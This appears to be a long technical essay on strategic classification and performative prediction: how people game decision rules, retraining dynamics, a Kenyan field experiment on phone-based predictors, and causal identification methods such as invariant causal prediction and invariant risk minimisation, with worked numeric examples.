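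In this example, moving the bar from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the bank's accuracy from 71 to 75 percent and the social burden from 0.21 to 0.57. A bar of 0.6 gives an accuracy of 74 percent with a burden of 0.36, so the last point of accuracy accounts for more than half of the added burden. Milli and colleagues prove that any bar that is more accurate than the naive one also raises the burden. They recommend choosing a bar between the two extremes.

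The burden can also differ between groups. If changing features is twice as hard for one group as for another and the groups are otherwise alike, the gap between their burdens equals the other group's burden, so it grows as the threshold for acceptance rises. The gap also grows if borrowers who repay tend to have lower scores in one group than in the other. In the 301,536 American credit scores that Milli and colleagues studied, Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. They had to assume how hard it is to raise a score, so their analysis shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

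If responses can improve outcomes, the bank may not need such a high bar. Shrivastava and colleagues prove that, with a single feature, the most accurate bar is then at least as high as the naive one and at most as high as the one that fully offsets gaming. In the example above, it stays at the upper limit of 0.7 even if people who raise their apparent chances of repaying really become that much more likely to repay.

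### When both sides gain

Góis and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, applicants can't be better off when a bank starts to anticipate their responses if they care only about getting accepted and what they spend on it. The bank's rule becomes stricter, so it accepts fewer people and makes them spend more. Horowitz and Rosenfeld measured how well off applicants were in the same way, as the average benefit from decisions minus costs. On card fraud, their most accurate algorithm scored −0.65, against 0.25 for ordinary training, even though it improved many more people's outcomes than ordinary training did.

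But an applicant who gets a home loan and then defaults may lose the home. If such a false positive costs her δ₂ in the long run and acceptance is worth δ, applicants gain on average from the stricter rule when δ₂ is greater than

(extra spending + δ × share of people who lose acceptance) / share of people no longer wrongly accepted

In the loan example, δ is 0.5. Moving from the rule with income and education to the bar at 0 raises average spending by less than 0.01. The share of accepted applicants falls by about 12 percentage points, and the 16 percent whom the old rule wrongly accepted now either repay or get rejected. The threshold for δ₂ is about 0.43, which is less than 0.5, so applicants can gain on average even if a loan that ends in default is still slightly better for the borrower than no loan.

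A more accurate rule can improve fewer outcomes. Horowitz and Rosenfeld construct an example in which everyone in a group starts with a bad outcome. The rule that improves the most outcomes gets all of them to change their features. Half then have good outcomes, and the rule accepts the other half by mistake. The most accurate rule gives nobody in the group a reason to change, so it makes no mistakes but improves no outcomes.

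Something similar happens in the loan example. Under the rule with education, about half of the applicants who have a well-off background and an income below −0.5 would raise their income enough to get a loan and repay it. This half makes up 6 percent of all applicants. They can't raise their income as far as 0, so the stricter rule gives them no reason to raise it at all. Their rejections are then counted as correct in the stricter rule's error rate of zero.

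## Keeping gameable features and allowing for the response

An employer who expects applicants to pad their public code can keep using it and allow for the padding. To do this in advance, she needs to know how much applicants will pad their code for a given reward, which a causal graph doesn't contain.

### Moving the bar

Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters gave this approach its name in *Strategic Classification* (2016). The decision-maker assumes what it costs people to change their features, works out everyone's best response to each possible rule, and picks the rule that makes the fewest errors after those responses. In the basic version, a response never changes anyone's outcome.

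Suppose an employer hires engineers using a test on which honest scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the good engineers are exactly those with honest scores of at least 50. Leaked answers cost 1 per point and the job is worth 10, so nobody buys more than 10 points. If the employer sets the bar at 50, she also hires everyone with an honest score between 40 and 50. If she sets it at 60, she makes no errors, but she imposes a social burden on good engineers with honest scores between 50 and 60, who have to buy points to be hired.

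This works because everyone pays the same price. If half the applicants can buy answers at half price, they will buy up to 20 points, and a bar of 60 wrongly admits the ones with honest scores between 40 and 50. A bar of 70 keeps them out but rejects full-price applicants with honest scores between 50 and 60. Any bar from 60 to 70 misclassifies 5 percent of applicants, the fewest possible, compared with 15 percent for a bar of 50.

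With many features, even finding the best rule can be difficult. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, note that the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient algorithm for a class of cost functions that includes the quadratic costs of the hiring model.

### How precisely people respond

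If everyone pays full price and the bar is 60, nobody should have a recorded score between 50 and 60, and a tenth of all applicants should have a score of exactly 60. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) prove that the standard assumptions lead to jumps of this kind unless nobody responds. The jumps arise because people who know the rule perfectly either move exactly to the bar or stay where they are. Letting costs differ between people doesn't remove them.

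Real data often have no such jumps. In a 2003 dataset of American credit scores, many lenders used a cutoff of 620 for their best rates, but the distribution of scores looks continuous. The review site Yelp rounds restaurants' ratings to the nearest half star, which affects how many customers they get. Restaurants can post fake reviews, but the number of restaurants does not jump significantly at the rounding thresholds.

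New York's high school exit exams did have jumps at the pass marks, because teachers grading them raised some scores to just above those marks. The jumps disappeared after grading reforms in 2012. The teachers knew the cutoff and could set the score, while students preparing for an exam have much less control over theirs.

The credit example is the weakest of the three, since lenders differ in their cutoffs and look at more than the score, as Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge. A smooth distribution counts against the assumption that people game the rule with perfect precision, but they may still game it imprecisely.

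Jagadeesan and colleagues propose an alternative model in which each person responds optimally to a slightly wrong version of the rule. An applicant with an honest score of 52 who wrongly believes the bar is 57 raises their score by 5 points and is still rejected because the real bar is higher. The best bar is lower than under the standard model, and it approaches the standard one as people's mistakes shrink. The lower bar also reduces the social burden. Within a broad class of models in which nobody puts more into gaming than acceptance is worth to them, the standard assumptions lead to the rule with the highest burden. A decision-maker who overestimates how precisely people respond therefore sets the bar too high, which burdens honest applicants in order to prevent gaming that wouldn't happen.

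### When the predictor changes the data

An alternative is to make no assumption about why people respond. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) write D(θ) for the distribution of features and outcomes that results when a decision-maker deploys a predictor with parameters θ, such as the weights in a regression. In Pearl's terms, D(θ) is the distribution after the intervention do(θ). The map from θ to D(θ) covers gaming, improvement, and predictions that change outcomes directly, as when a bank judges a borrower risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

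There are two ways for a predictor to be the best one in this setting:

- It is performatively optimal if no other predictor would have a lower error on the data that it would itself bring about.
- It is performatively stable if no other predictor has a lower error on the data that the deployed one has brought about.

A stable predictor is one that retraining leaves unchanged. The hiring model shows how the two can differ. The employer predicts skill from practice X and contributions Z as X + w(Z − X), and applicants pad in proportion to the weight w, some more easily than others. In the earlier example, a weight of 1/2 led to padding with variance 4, so a weight of w leads to padding with variance 16w². Retraining then gives the next weight as

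1/(2 + 16w²)

Starting from 1/2, the weights are 0.17, 0.41, 0.21, 0.37 and so on, and they slowly settle at about 0.295. This is the stable weight, and its error is 0.705. But the error of any weight w, after applicants have responded to it, is

(1 − w)² + w² + 16w⁴

This is lowest at w = 1/4, where it equals 0.6875. An employer who deploys a weight of 1/4 will find that 1/3 fits the resulting data better. If she switches to 1/3, applicants pad more and her error rises to about 0.75. To get the lowest error, she has to commit to 1/4 even though 1/3 fits her data better.

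Retraining may also never settle. Suppose applicants differ twice as much in how easily they pad, so that the variance is 64w².

| Round | Weight on code | Error on the data used for training | Error after applicants respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Long run, odd rounds | 0.43 | 0.57 | 2.63 |
| Long run, even rounds | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

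In every second round, the employer deploys a predictor that looks good but turns out much worse than practice alone, which has an error of 1. A fixed weight of 0.17 would have an error of 0.77 every time. The earlier argument that retraining makes public code safe to keep fails here because it assumed that applicants pad by the same amount whatever the new weight is.

### When retraining settles

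Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the predictor. Their condition involves three quantities:

- The sensitivity ε limits how far the data distribution can move per unit of change in the parameters. They measure this with the earth mover's distance, the least average distance by which one would have to shift the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
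- The strong convexity γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards, for every single data point, as the parameters move away from their best values.
- The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change.

If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable predictor, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. When this factor is 1/2, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its starting value. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the three assumptions is dropped. But it can also converge when the condition doesn't hold. For the regression in the hiring model, γ is zero, because an applicant with X = Z = 0 gives the same error whatever the weights are, yet retraining still converged in the milder example.

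When everyone else responds perfectly to a hard cutoff, even a few inattentive people can prevent stability. Take the test with leaked answers at full price and a bar of 60, and suppose a tenth of applicants never buy any. Some of them score between 50 and 60, and the employer finds out that they are good engineers, so retraining lowers the bar to 50. Applicants who would honestly score between 40 and 50 then buy just enough answers to score exactly 50, and retraining puts the bar just above them. They buy slightly more each time the bar rises, until it reaches about 54.7. At that point, rejecting them would also mean rejecting too many good engineers, so retraining drops the bar back to 50. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that under the standard model, no stable rules of the desirable kind exist if any fraction of people, however small, doesn't respond strategically.

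### Stable but bad

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable points to echo chambers, because no other predictor does better on the data that a stable predictor brings about. Suppose a bank forecasts the same default probability for all its customers and charges a high interest rate if the forecast is above 20 percent and a low rate otherwise. At the high rate 40 percent of customers default, and at the low rate 5 percent do. Forecasts of 40 percent and 5 percent are then both stable, but the first has a mean squared error of 0.24 and the second only 0.0475. A bank that starts with 40 percent will never discover this by retraining, because on the data it collects at the high rate, a forecast of 5 percent has an error of 0.36.

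If the loss is strongly convex and the response is weak, this can't happen. Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable predictor then lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L bounds how quickly the loss changes with the data. In the bank's case, the response jumps at 20 percent, so no finite ε describes it.

An optimal predictor can also reduce its error by making some people's outcomes worse. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, or fitting the data as they are, from steering, or moving people to where they are easier to predict. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, half the people have a feature X = 1 and half have X = −1, and the chance of a good outcome is 1/2 + μX + εθX. The decision-maker forecasts 1/2 + θX. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.14, and the forecasts are correct on average. The optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε),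 or 0.25. The decision-maker then forecasts a 25 percent chance for people with X = −1, and 32.5 percent of them have a good outcome. If she had forecast 50 percent for everyone, 40 percent of this group would have had one. The optimal forecasts are exaggerated, but their squared error is slightly lower than that of the stable forecasts (0.225 against 0.230) because they make outcomes more predictable, in this group by making good outcomes rarer.

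### Stability from causes, and stability from mixing

Predicting from causes is one way to reach stability however strongly people respond. Bogdan Kulynych made this connection in *Causal Prediction Can Induce Performative Stability* (2022). The distribution of the outcome given its causes stays the same when people respond, so an employer who uses only practice will get the same predictor every time she retrains.

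This stability holds only among predictors that use practice alone. If the employer also considers public code, she will notice that nobody pads it any more and that giving it a weight of 1/2 would halve her error. The stable predictor's error is 1, while the best predictor that uses code has an error of 0.6875 in the milder example. Predicting from causes also doesn't guarantee stability when the prediction itself affects the outcome, as with the bank's interest rates, because the equation for the outcome then changes with the predictor.

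Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, reach stability without assuming anything about how people respond. They use "no-regret" algorithms, which update a predictor after each round of data. Such an algorithm's average regret is the gap between its average loss and that of the best single predictor chosen with hindsight for the same data, and this gap shrinks toward zero over time. Gradient descent is one such algorithm for convex losses. Suppose the decision-maker runs the algorithm for T rounds and then picks one of the T predictors at random each time she needs one. On the data that this mixture brings about, no fixed predictor can beat it by more than the average regret. The average regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√T for convex losses, and roughly in proportion to 1/T for squared error.

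Randomising helps because a single stable predictor may not exist. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. If the predictor is retrained on the latest data, its forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever and are wrong by 1 every time. But someone who picks at random, with equal probability, between forecasting 1/2 and forecasting slightly more than 1/2 sees equal numbers of zeros and ones on average, and no fixed forecast fits those outcomes better than 1/2. Jumps like this occur in practice. Wisconsin public schools give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and actual graduation rates jump at that cutoff. Even when a single stable predictor exists, finding it can be computationally intractable if the response is strong.

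The theorem guarantees stability, but not accuracy. The bank that starts by forecasting 40 percent also has no regret, since 40 percent is the best forecast for the data it sees. Farina and Perdomo's result therefore explains why common learning methods remain stable when people respond, but it gives no reason to think they find a good predictor.

### Paying people to reveal their costs

Björkegren and colleagues ran an experiment in Kenya to test whether a decision-maker can measure how people respond to a predictor and use that to build a better one. They chose a setting where gaming was already a problem, lending through phone apps. These apps decide whom to lend to partly from how applicants use their phones, and one estimate from around the time of the experiment was that 27 percent of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. According to a news report they cite, a swindler used 30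 SIM cards over several months to work out one lender's rule, then took $30,000 in a single day and disappeared.

Regulations prevented the researchers from making loans. Instead, 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi installed an app that recorded over 1,000 aspects of their phone use, including calls, texts, battery level and location. Each week the app gave them a new "challenge" and paid them through mobile money. In the later part of the experiment, participants could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings (about US$10) a week.

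In some weeks participants got a fixed payment whatever they did, which showed how they normally used their phones. In others, the app paid them for one randomly chosen behaviour at a randomly chosen rate, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. Sometimes the rate was negative. If an extra *a* actions cost someone (*c*/2)*a*², a reward of *b* per action leads her to do *b*/*c* more of them, so the researchers could work out *c* from the reward and the change in behaviour. (The response was in fact roughly proportional to the reward, though people reacted less to penalties.)

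For texts sent, *c* was 0.035, which implies about 29 extra texts a week for a reward of one cent each. For calls made, it was 0.48, which implies about two extra calls. Making the average call longer was so hard that nobody would do it for such rewards. On average, people with advanced technical skills found it 9 percent easier to change their behaviour. Unexplained differences were much larger, and someone at the 90th percentile of ability found gaming twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

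The individual estimates were often imprecise. Paying for one behaviour sometimes changed another. For example, people whom the app paid for missed incoming calls also sent more texts. But about 95 percent of these cross-effects weren't statistically significant, so Björkegren and colleagues set all of them to zero. In Miller and colleagues' example, the cross term C₁₂ determined whether a predictor made applicants better or worse engineers, so a decision-maker who cares about improvement would need a much larger experiment than this one to estimate the cross-effects.

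In the last eight weeks, the app paid people according to a prediction about them, for instance up to 1,000 shillings "if the app guesses that you are a high-income earner". Other predictions concerned intelligence, marital status, technical skills and past phone activity. None of these could change during the week, so every response was gaming. Participants faced one of two kinds of rule, each using at most three behaviours:

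- The ordinary rule came from LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak features, fitted to normal phone use.
- The robust rule minimised the predicted error after people had responded at their estimated costs.

The ordinary rule for income paid about 0.6 shillings for each call made and 0.07 for each text received, and deducted 0.4 for each text sent. The robust rule kept most of the weight on calls, cut the deduction to 0.1 for each text sent, and replaced texts received with evening texts, which are harder to change.

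The researchers also varied how much people knew. Some learned only what the app was trying to predict. Others saw the full formula in plain language and a calculator that showed what they would earn for different amounts of phone use. Across all predictions, people who saw the formula moved in the rewarded direction in about 75 percent of the estimates, compared with 38 percent for those who didn't see it.

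### How the rules performed

The table gives the typical error in dollars, which is the root-mean-square difference between what the app paid and what it would have paid based on the truth.

| | Income, ordinary | Income, robust | All predictions, ordinary | All predictions, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal phone use | 3.57 | 3.58 | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Rule secret | 3.55 | 3.53 | 3.78 | 3.71 |
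| Rule disclosed | 3.68 | 3.48 | 4.64 | 4.13 |
| Model's forecast for a disclosed rule | 3.70 | 3.59 | 7.78 | 4.02 |

When people knew the formula, the robust rules' error was 11 percent lower than the ordinary rules' across all predictions (p = 0.02). For income alone, the difference was 5 percent and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.50), since fewer than 100 person-weeks were available for each disclosed rule. When the rules were secret, the robust rules were only 2 percent better.

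Disclosing an ordinary rule raised its error by 23 percent. A disclosed robust rule had an error 9 percent above that of a secret ordinary rule, so allowing for the response removed more than half of the error added by disclosure. This result is relevant to the common practice of keeping rules secret to prevent gaming, which conflicts with people's interest in knowing how a bank or government judges them.

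The experiment probably overstates the typical benefit. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in the online appendix that they chose what to predict partly by whether the two methods produced sufficiently different rules, which favours predictions that are easy to game. Phone use also explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income and in intelligence, so for these outcomes a flat payment to everyone might have done nearly as well. The researchers did not test a flat payment in the field.

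The method may still be useful to people who can't run such an experiment. The model greatly overestimated how much people would game the ordinary rules, forecasting an error of $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64, but it still identified rules that worked better. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works mainly by avoiding rules that are prone to gaming, and that rough estimates of the costs may be enough for this. They also asked 171 people, mostly online survey workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to various rewards. These guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, a rule for predicting income based on the guesses still achieved most of the improvement that the measured costs gave, but for predicting intelligence the guesses made no real difference.

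### Excluding features and retraining in the same data

Björkegren and colleagues used their estimated costs to simulate the two usual alternatives, one of which was to let LASSO choose only from the half or quarter of behaviours that are hardest to change. This restriction made the rules less vulnerable but removed useful information, and sometimes no remaining behaviour was predictive enough to include. The robust rules did better in these simulations. That is some evidence against excluding features because they are easy to change, but it doesn't test excluding non-causal ones. Neither sending texts nor receiving long calls causes a high income, so a predictor restricted to causes would have had few or no features to use here.

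The other alternative was retraining. For both income and intelligence, the retrained rules came close to the robust one after about four rounds and then got worse. The decline was small for income, but the rules for intelligence ended up less accurate than before any retraining. In an artificial example designed to make gaming matter a great deal, retraining alternated between two kinds of rule. The ordinary rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded, while the robust rule had errors of 7.3 and 6.9, respectively.

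These simulations assume that people behave exactly as the model predicts, which favors the method built on that model. The field comparison doesn't have this weakness, but it included only the ordinary and robust rules.

### Ranking those who game the most

A decision-maker who can't prevent gaming may still want to know who games the most, for instance to decide whom to audit. The American government pays private health insurers more for patients with more serious diagnoses, which gives insurers a reason to exaggerate. In *Who's Gaming the System?* (2024), Chang and colleagues represent each insurer's tendency to game with a single number. They show that data on diagnoses are enough to rank insurers by this number, but not to determine its value.

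Suppose one insurer records a certain illness in 14 percent of its patients and another in 10 percent of very similar patients. The first exaggerates more, whether the true rate is 10 percent and the second is honest, or the true rate is 7 percent and both exaggerate. We can estimate this difference as a causal effect, with the insurer as the treatment and the recorded diagnosis as the outcome. As usual with such estimates, if the first insurer's patients are sicker in ways that the data don't include, it will seem to exaggerate more than it does.

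Chang and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data, then applied it to diagnosis coding in the United States, where it highlighted features associated with gaming. Without audits, this association can make the ranking more plausible but can't confirm it.

### What the decision-maker has to know

| Approach | What it requires | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic classification | Costs of changing each feature, and how precisely people respond | New data after deployment |
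| Retraining | Outcomes after each deployment, and a weak enough response if a single predictor is to settle | Costs and causal graph |
| Measured costs, as in Kenya | Experiments that reward each feature, and a formula for costs | Knowledge of costs in advance |
| Causes or the stable blanket | Causal graph, and which features people can change | Costs |
| Ranking insurers | Comparable patients at every insurer | True rates of illness |

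The requirements overlap more than the table shows. Basic strategic classification and the method used in Kenya both make the causal assumption that the outcome stays fixed when people respond. That assumption was safe for income over a single week. For an employer who rewards public code, it holds in the original hiring model but not in the reversed one, where people learn engineering by publishing code.

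The original weight of 1/2 on public code stays accurate in the reversed model. An employer who wrongly treats skill as fixed would cut the weight to 1/4 to allow for padding, and her error would rise from 0.5 to at least 0.625. She could learn how much code applicants add for a given reward by paying some of them to publish more, as the Kenyan app paid for texts. She would also have to measure their skill afterwards to find out whether the weight needs cutting.

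## Why causes are hard to identify from data

The employer would rather use the records she already has than run an experiment to learn whether publishing code builds skill. But as the reversed hiring model showed, records may not be enough to answer such a question, no matter how many she has. This problem can arise with only two variables and no hidden confounder.

### Two directions, one distribution

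Suppose skill Y is practice X plus independent noise, Y := X + U_Y, where X and U_Y are normal with variance 1. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) gives formulas for reversing any model of this kind. Here the reversed model is X := Y/2 + V, where Y has variance 2 and V has variance 1/2. The two models have the same joint distribution, but an extra unit of practice raises skill by 1 in the first and has no effect on skill in the second, where the two are correlated because skilled people practise more.

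This symmetry depends on the straight line and the normal noise. Suppose instead that practice is 0 or 1, and that skill equals practice plus luck, which is 0 or 1 with equal chances. At either level of practice, skill then has two equally likely values one unit apart. In the other direction, someone with a skill of 0 or 2 can have only one level of practice, while someone with a skill of 1 could have either. So only the model in which practice causes skill can be written as a function plus independent noise. A curved relation can reveal the direction in the same way. With real data, researchers regress each variable on the other and pick the direction in which the leftover errors depend less on the input. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) reports a proof that the models that fit in both directions all fall into five classes, one of which is the straight line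 with normal noise.

Knowing the noise variances can also help. In the normal example, the two noises have equal variances if practice causes skill (1 and 1) but not if skill causes practice (2 and 1/2). But measuring skill in other units would change this comparison, so the employer needs a reason to expect equal variances in the units she uses.

All these methods make up for the missing information by assuming something about the form of the equations. Mooij and colleagues also assume that there is no hidden confounder, no feedback and no selection of cases. Even so, one of their best methods got only about 63 percent of real pairs right.

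### What a perfect designer of incentives would know

Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who wants to reward improvement faces the same problem. Their Theorem 4.1 assumes a designer who never fails at this task. Given the joint distribution of the features and the outcome, along with people's costs of changing their features, she either returns a predictor that raises the average outcome, so that I(f) is positive, or reports that none exists. The theorem shows that if we know which pairs of variables have an arrow between them, but not which way any arrow points, we can find the direction of every arrow by giving the designer one problem per arrow.

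The main assumption is that for every arrow V → W, some way of setting V, possibly based on a person's other features, raises the average of W. This holds for additive noise models that satisfy faithfulness. It fails for the earlier example Y = εX, where changing X raises Y for half the people and lowers it by the same amount for the rest, so the average stays the same. The variables must also be bounded.

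To prove this for one arrow, say the one between practice and skill, let B be the largest size that any variable can have.

1. Call skill the outcome, and give the designer all the other variables as features, plus an exact copy of each person's original practice.
2. Make changes to practice free, and charge 2B for changing anything else. Predictions lie between −B and B, so nobody can gain by changing anything except practice.
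3. If skill causes practice, no change in practice can affect skill, because a route from practice back to skill would complete a cycle. The designer has to report that no suitable predictor exists.
4. If practice causes skill, the assumption provides a target level of practice for each person that would raise average skill. A predictor could give 1 to people who are at their target and 0 to everyone else. Moving is free, so everyone would move. A suitable predictor therefore exists, and the designer has to return one.

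So her answer shows which way the arrow points. The copy is there because a person's target may depend on how much she originally practised. If the predictor calculated the target from her current practice, the target would change whenever she practised more or less.

The theorem shows that designing incentives is at least as hard as finding the direction of causal arrows, but the direction is sometimes easy to find. An employer can run an experiment, or may know that one variable was settled years before the other. Miller and colleagues write that their results "are not hardness results per se" and that they know of no barrier beyond the usual failures of identification. The theorem does show that no designer can always succeed using only the distribution and the costs. In the normal example above, the designer would have the same information in both cases, although a suitable predictor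 exists in only one of them.

Podimata describes designing good incentives as equivalent to identifying the causal model, but the theorem proves only one direction of this equivalence. Knowing every arrow isn't enough to design good incentives. In the earlier example with mentors, rewarding practice lowered skill because mentoring mattered three times as much as practice, and the arrows don't show how large each effect is.

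Miller and colleagues prove a similar result about costs. Several earlier papers assume that an action costs more the more it raises the outcome, and costs nothing if it doesn't raise the outcome. Anyone who can write down such a cost function already knows the causes. In a linear model with 3 causes and 5 other features, the costs of raising and lowering each feature, 16 numbers in all, are enough to identify the causes and tell whether increasing each one raises or lowers the outcome. Later work often takes the causal graph as given. For example, *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) allows people to be unsure how strong the causal effects are but assumes that everyone knows the graph.

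### A real cause with the wrong slope

Knowing that practice causes skill doesn't tell the employer how much an extra unit of practice is worth. Suppose some applicants get more support from family and teachers, which the employer doesn't record. Support leads people to practise more and also builds skill directly:

- X := U + e (practice)
- Y := X + U + n (skill)

Suppose practice is X = U + e and skill is Y = X + U + n, where support U and the noises e and n are independent and have variance 1. Raising practice by 1 raises skill by 1. However, the covariance of X and Y is 3 and the variance of X is 2, so regressing skill on practice gives a slope of 1.5. The extra 0.5 arises because people who practise one unit more have, on average, half a unit more support, which also raises skill.

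The predictor 1.5X has an error of 1.5 on past applicants. If everyone then practises 2 units more, skill rises by 2 but the prediction rises by 3, so the error becomes 2.5. A predictor with the causal slope of 1 has an error of 2 before and after the change. The employer must therefore choose between a predictor that is more accurate now and one whose error stays the same when applicants practise more. She faced the same choice with public code, but here her only feature is a cause and nobody is gaming it.

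If she did record support, she could compare people who have the same amount of it. Among them the slope is 1. This method is called back-door adjustment. For a set of recorded variables S, the formula is

P(y | do(x)) = Σₛ P(y | x, s) P(s)

Adjusting for S gives the right answer if S contains no descendant of X and blocks every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. In the earlier loan example, 94 percent of high earners and 46 percent of low earners repay. The gap exists partly because high earners more often come from well-off families. Suppose half of all applicants have a well-off background, and that among high earners, 100 percent of those with that background repay and 70 percent of those without it do. Then 85 percent of applicants would repay if everyone had a high income. The same calculation for low incomes gives 55 percent, so a high income raises the repayment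 rate by 30 percentage points, less than the 48-point gap in the raw data.

Adjusting for more variables can make a causal estimate worse. In the original hiring model, practice has no confounder and its slope is correctly 1. If the employer adds public code to the regression, the slope on practice falls to 1/2, because code is a descendant of skill. The new regression predicts past applicants better but underestimates the effect of practice.

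If nobody recorded support, measuring another variable can sometimes help. Suppose practice builds skill only through mastery of tools, M, and support has no direct effect on mastery, so that M := X + noise and Y := M + U + n. Regressing skill on practice still gives 1.5. But mastery rises by one unit with each extra unit of practice, and among people who practise equally, skill rises by one unit with each extra unit of mastery. Multiplying these two slopes gives the true effect of practice on skill, which is 1.

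Pearl's do-calculus covers both methods and many others. Its three rules let us drop an observation, drop an intervention, or replace an intervention with an observation when the graph meets certain conditions. We can compute an effect from ordinary records if some sequence of these steps removes every "do" from its formula. Otherwise, the effect is not identifiable from that graph and those records, as happens when the graph has only practice, skill and a hidden confounder.

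The do-calculus takes the graph as given. The calculation with mastered tools, for instance, works only if support has no direct effect on mastery, and an employer who didn't record support can't check that.

### Searching for sets that stay invariant

Data from several environments, such as different years or regions, can partly substitute for a causal graph. Peters and colleagues use such data in a method called invariant causal prediction, which doesn't require knowing what changed between the environments.

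1. For every subset of the features, including the empty one, regress the outcome on that subset and test whether the coefficients and the typical size of the errors are the same in all environments.
2. Keep the subsets that pass.
3. Report the features that belong to every subset kept.

If nothing intervened on the outcome and the outcome shares no hidden confounder with its causes, the full set of causes is invariant. A test at the 5 percent level then keeps this set at least 95 percent of the time. The method reports only features that appear in every subset it keeps, so whenever it keeps the full set of causes, every reported feature is a cause. This guarantee holds however many subsets the method tries.

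The table shows what would happen in the original hiring model with plenty of data. The employer compares an ordinary year with a year in which everyone practised 2 units more, a year in which everyone added 2 units of trivial code, or both of those years.

| Features | Practice differed | Padding differed | Both years included |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Practice | Passes | Passes | Passes |
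| Code | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Practice and code | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| **Reported as causes** | Practice | Nothing | Practice |

If only padding differed between the two years, the distribution of skill stayed the same, so the empty set passes and the method reports nothing. If only practice differed, the method correctly reports practice. But practice and code together also pass, and a predictor that uses both has half the error. An employer who wants the most accurate predictor that has been stable so far would choose this one, but it would fail as soon as applicants found out that code counts. Invariance across past environments covers only the kinds of change those environments contained, and a new predictor can lead people to make changes they had no reason to make before.

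With a single environment, every subset passes and the method identifies no causes. Peters and colleagues note that an employer can create environments by splitting her records, as long as skill doesn't affect the variable she splits on. She could use the region where applicants grew up, but not their later salary. In the example with hidden support, if practice rises by 2 in one year while support stays the same, every subset fails, so the employer at least learns that one of her assumptions is wrong.

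Searching for an invariant subset of features is a further obstacle. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, and 30 have more than a billion. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proves that merely deciding whether a useful invariant subset exists is NP-hard, even with two environments, linear relations and exactly known covariances. Ordinary regression with many features has fast approximate methods that predict well even when they select the wrong features. The paper shows that no fast method can guarantee the same for invariance unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

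They also argue that a predictor restricted to invariant features can be too cautious. Suppose a program must tell cows from camels, and the background colour matches the animal in 95 percent of photos from one source and 70 percent from another. Background colour isn't invariant, so an invariant predictor ignores it, although it would help wherever it matches more than half the time. Their method penalises each feature according to how much it can make predictions vary between environments. As the decision-maker raises the penalty, the predictor changes gradually from the most accurate one on past data to the causal one. The method can also be fast if the variables are related simply enough.

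How much the environments differ also matters. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) find in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that, for one kind of shift, the number of cases needed in each environment grows with the inverse square of a measure of diversity, so halving the diversity quadruples the number. Under an assumption about the difficulty of a related problem, they also show that sometimes no fast method can find an invariant structure even when the data are sufficient to determine it.

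### Invariant risk minimisation

Testing subsets of features makes little sense when the input is an image and each feature is one pixel. In 2019 Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation for such cases. A neural network turns the input into a representation, and a final layer makes the prediction from it. The aim is to learn a representation for which the same final layer is best in every environment.

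This condition is hard to enforce directly, so the practical version tests something simpler. It multiplies the prediction by a number w and checks whether moving w slightly away from 1 would lower the error in any environment. Training then minimises

Σₑ [ Lₑ(f) + λ × (slope of Lₑ(w·f) at w = 1)² ]

where Lₑ(f) is the error of predictor f in environment e, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

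*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that the simpler test can accept the wrong predictor. In the paper's example, the shape in an image matches the label 90 percent of the time in every environment. The colour matches 80 percent of the time in one training environment, 75 percent in the other, and only 10 percent in a new environment. The table gives half the mean squared error, with labels coded as −1 and 1.

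| Predictor | Colour matches 80% | Colour matches 75% | Colour matches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact invariance (shape only) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Simpler test | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The simpler test does worse in the new environment than making no attempt at invariance. More environments of this kind wouldn't help, because for a given predictor the slope in the formula changes linearly with how often the colour matches, so a slope that is zero in two environments is zero in all of them. The test does work for some other numbers. Suppose the shape matches 75 percent of the time, and the colour matches 90 percent of the time in one training environment and 80 percent in the other. Ordinary training follows the colour and is wrong 90 percent of the time once the colour matches only 10 percent. In this case, the simpler test finds the predictor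 that uses only shape.

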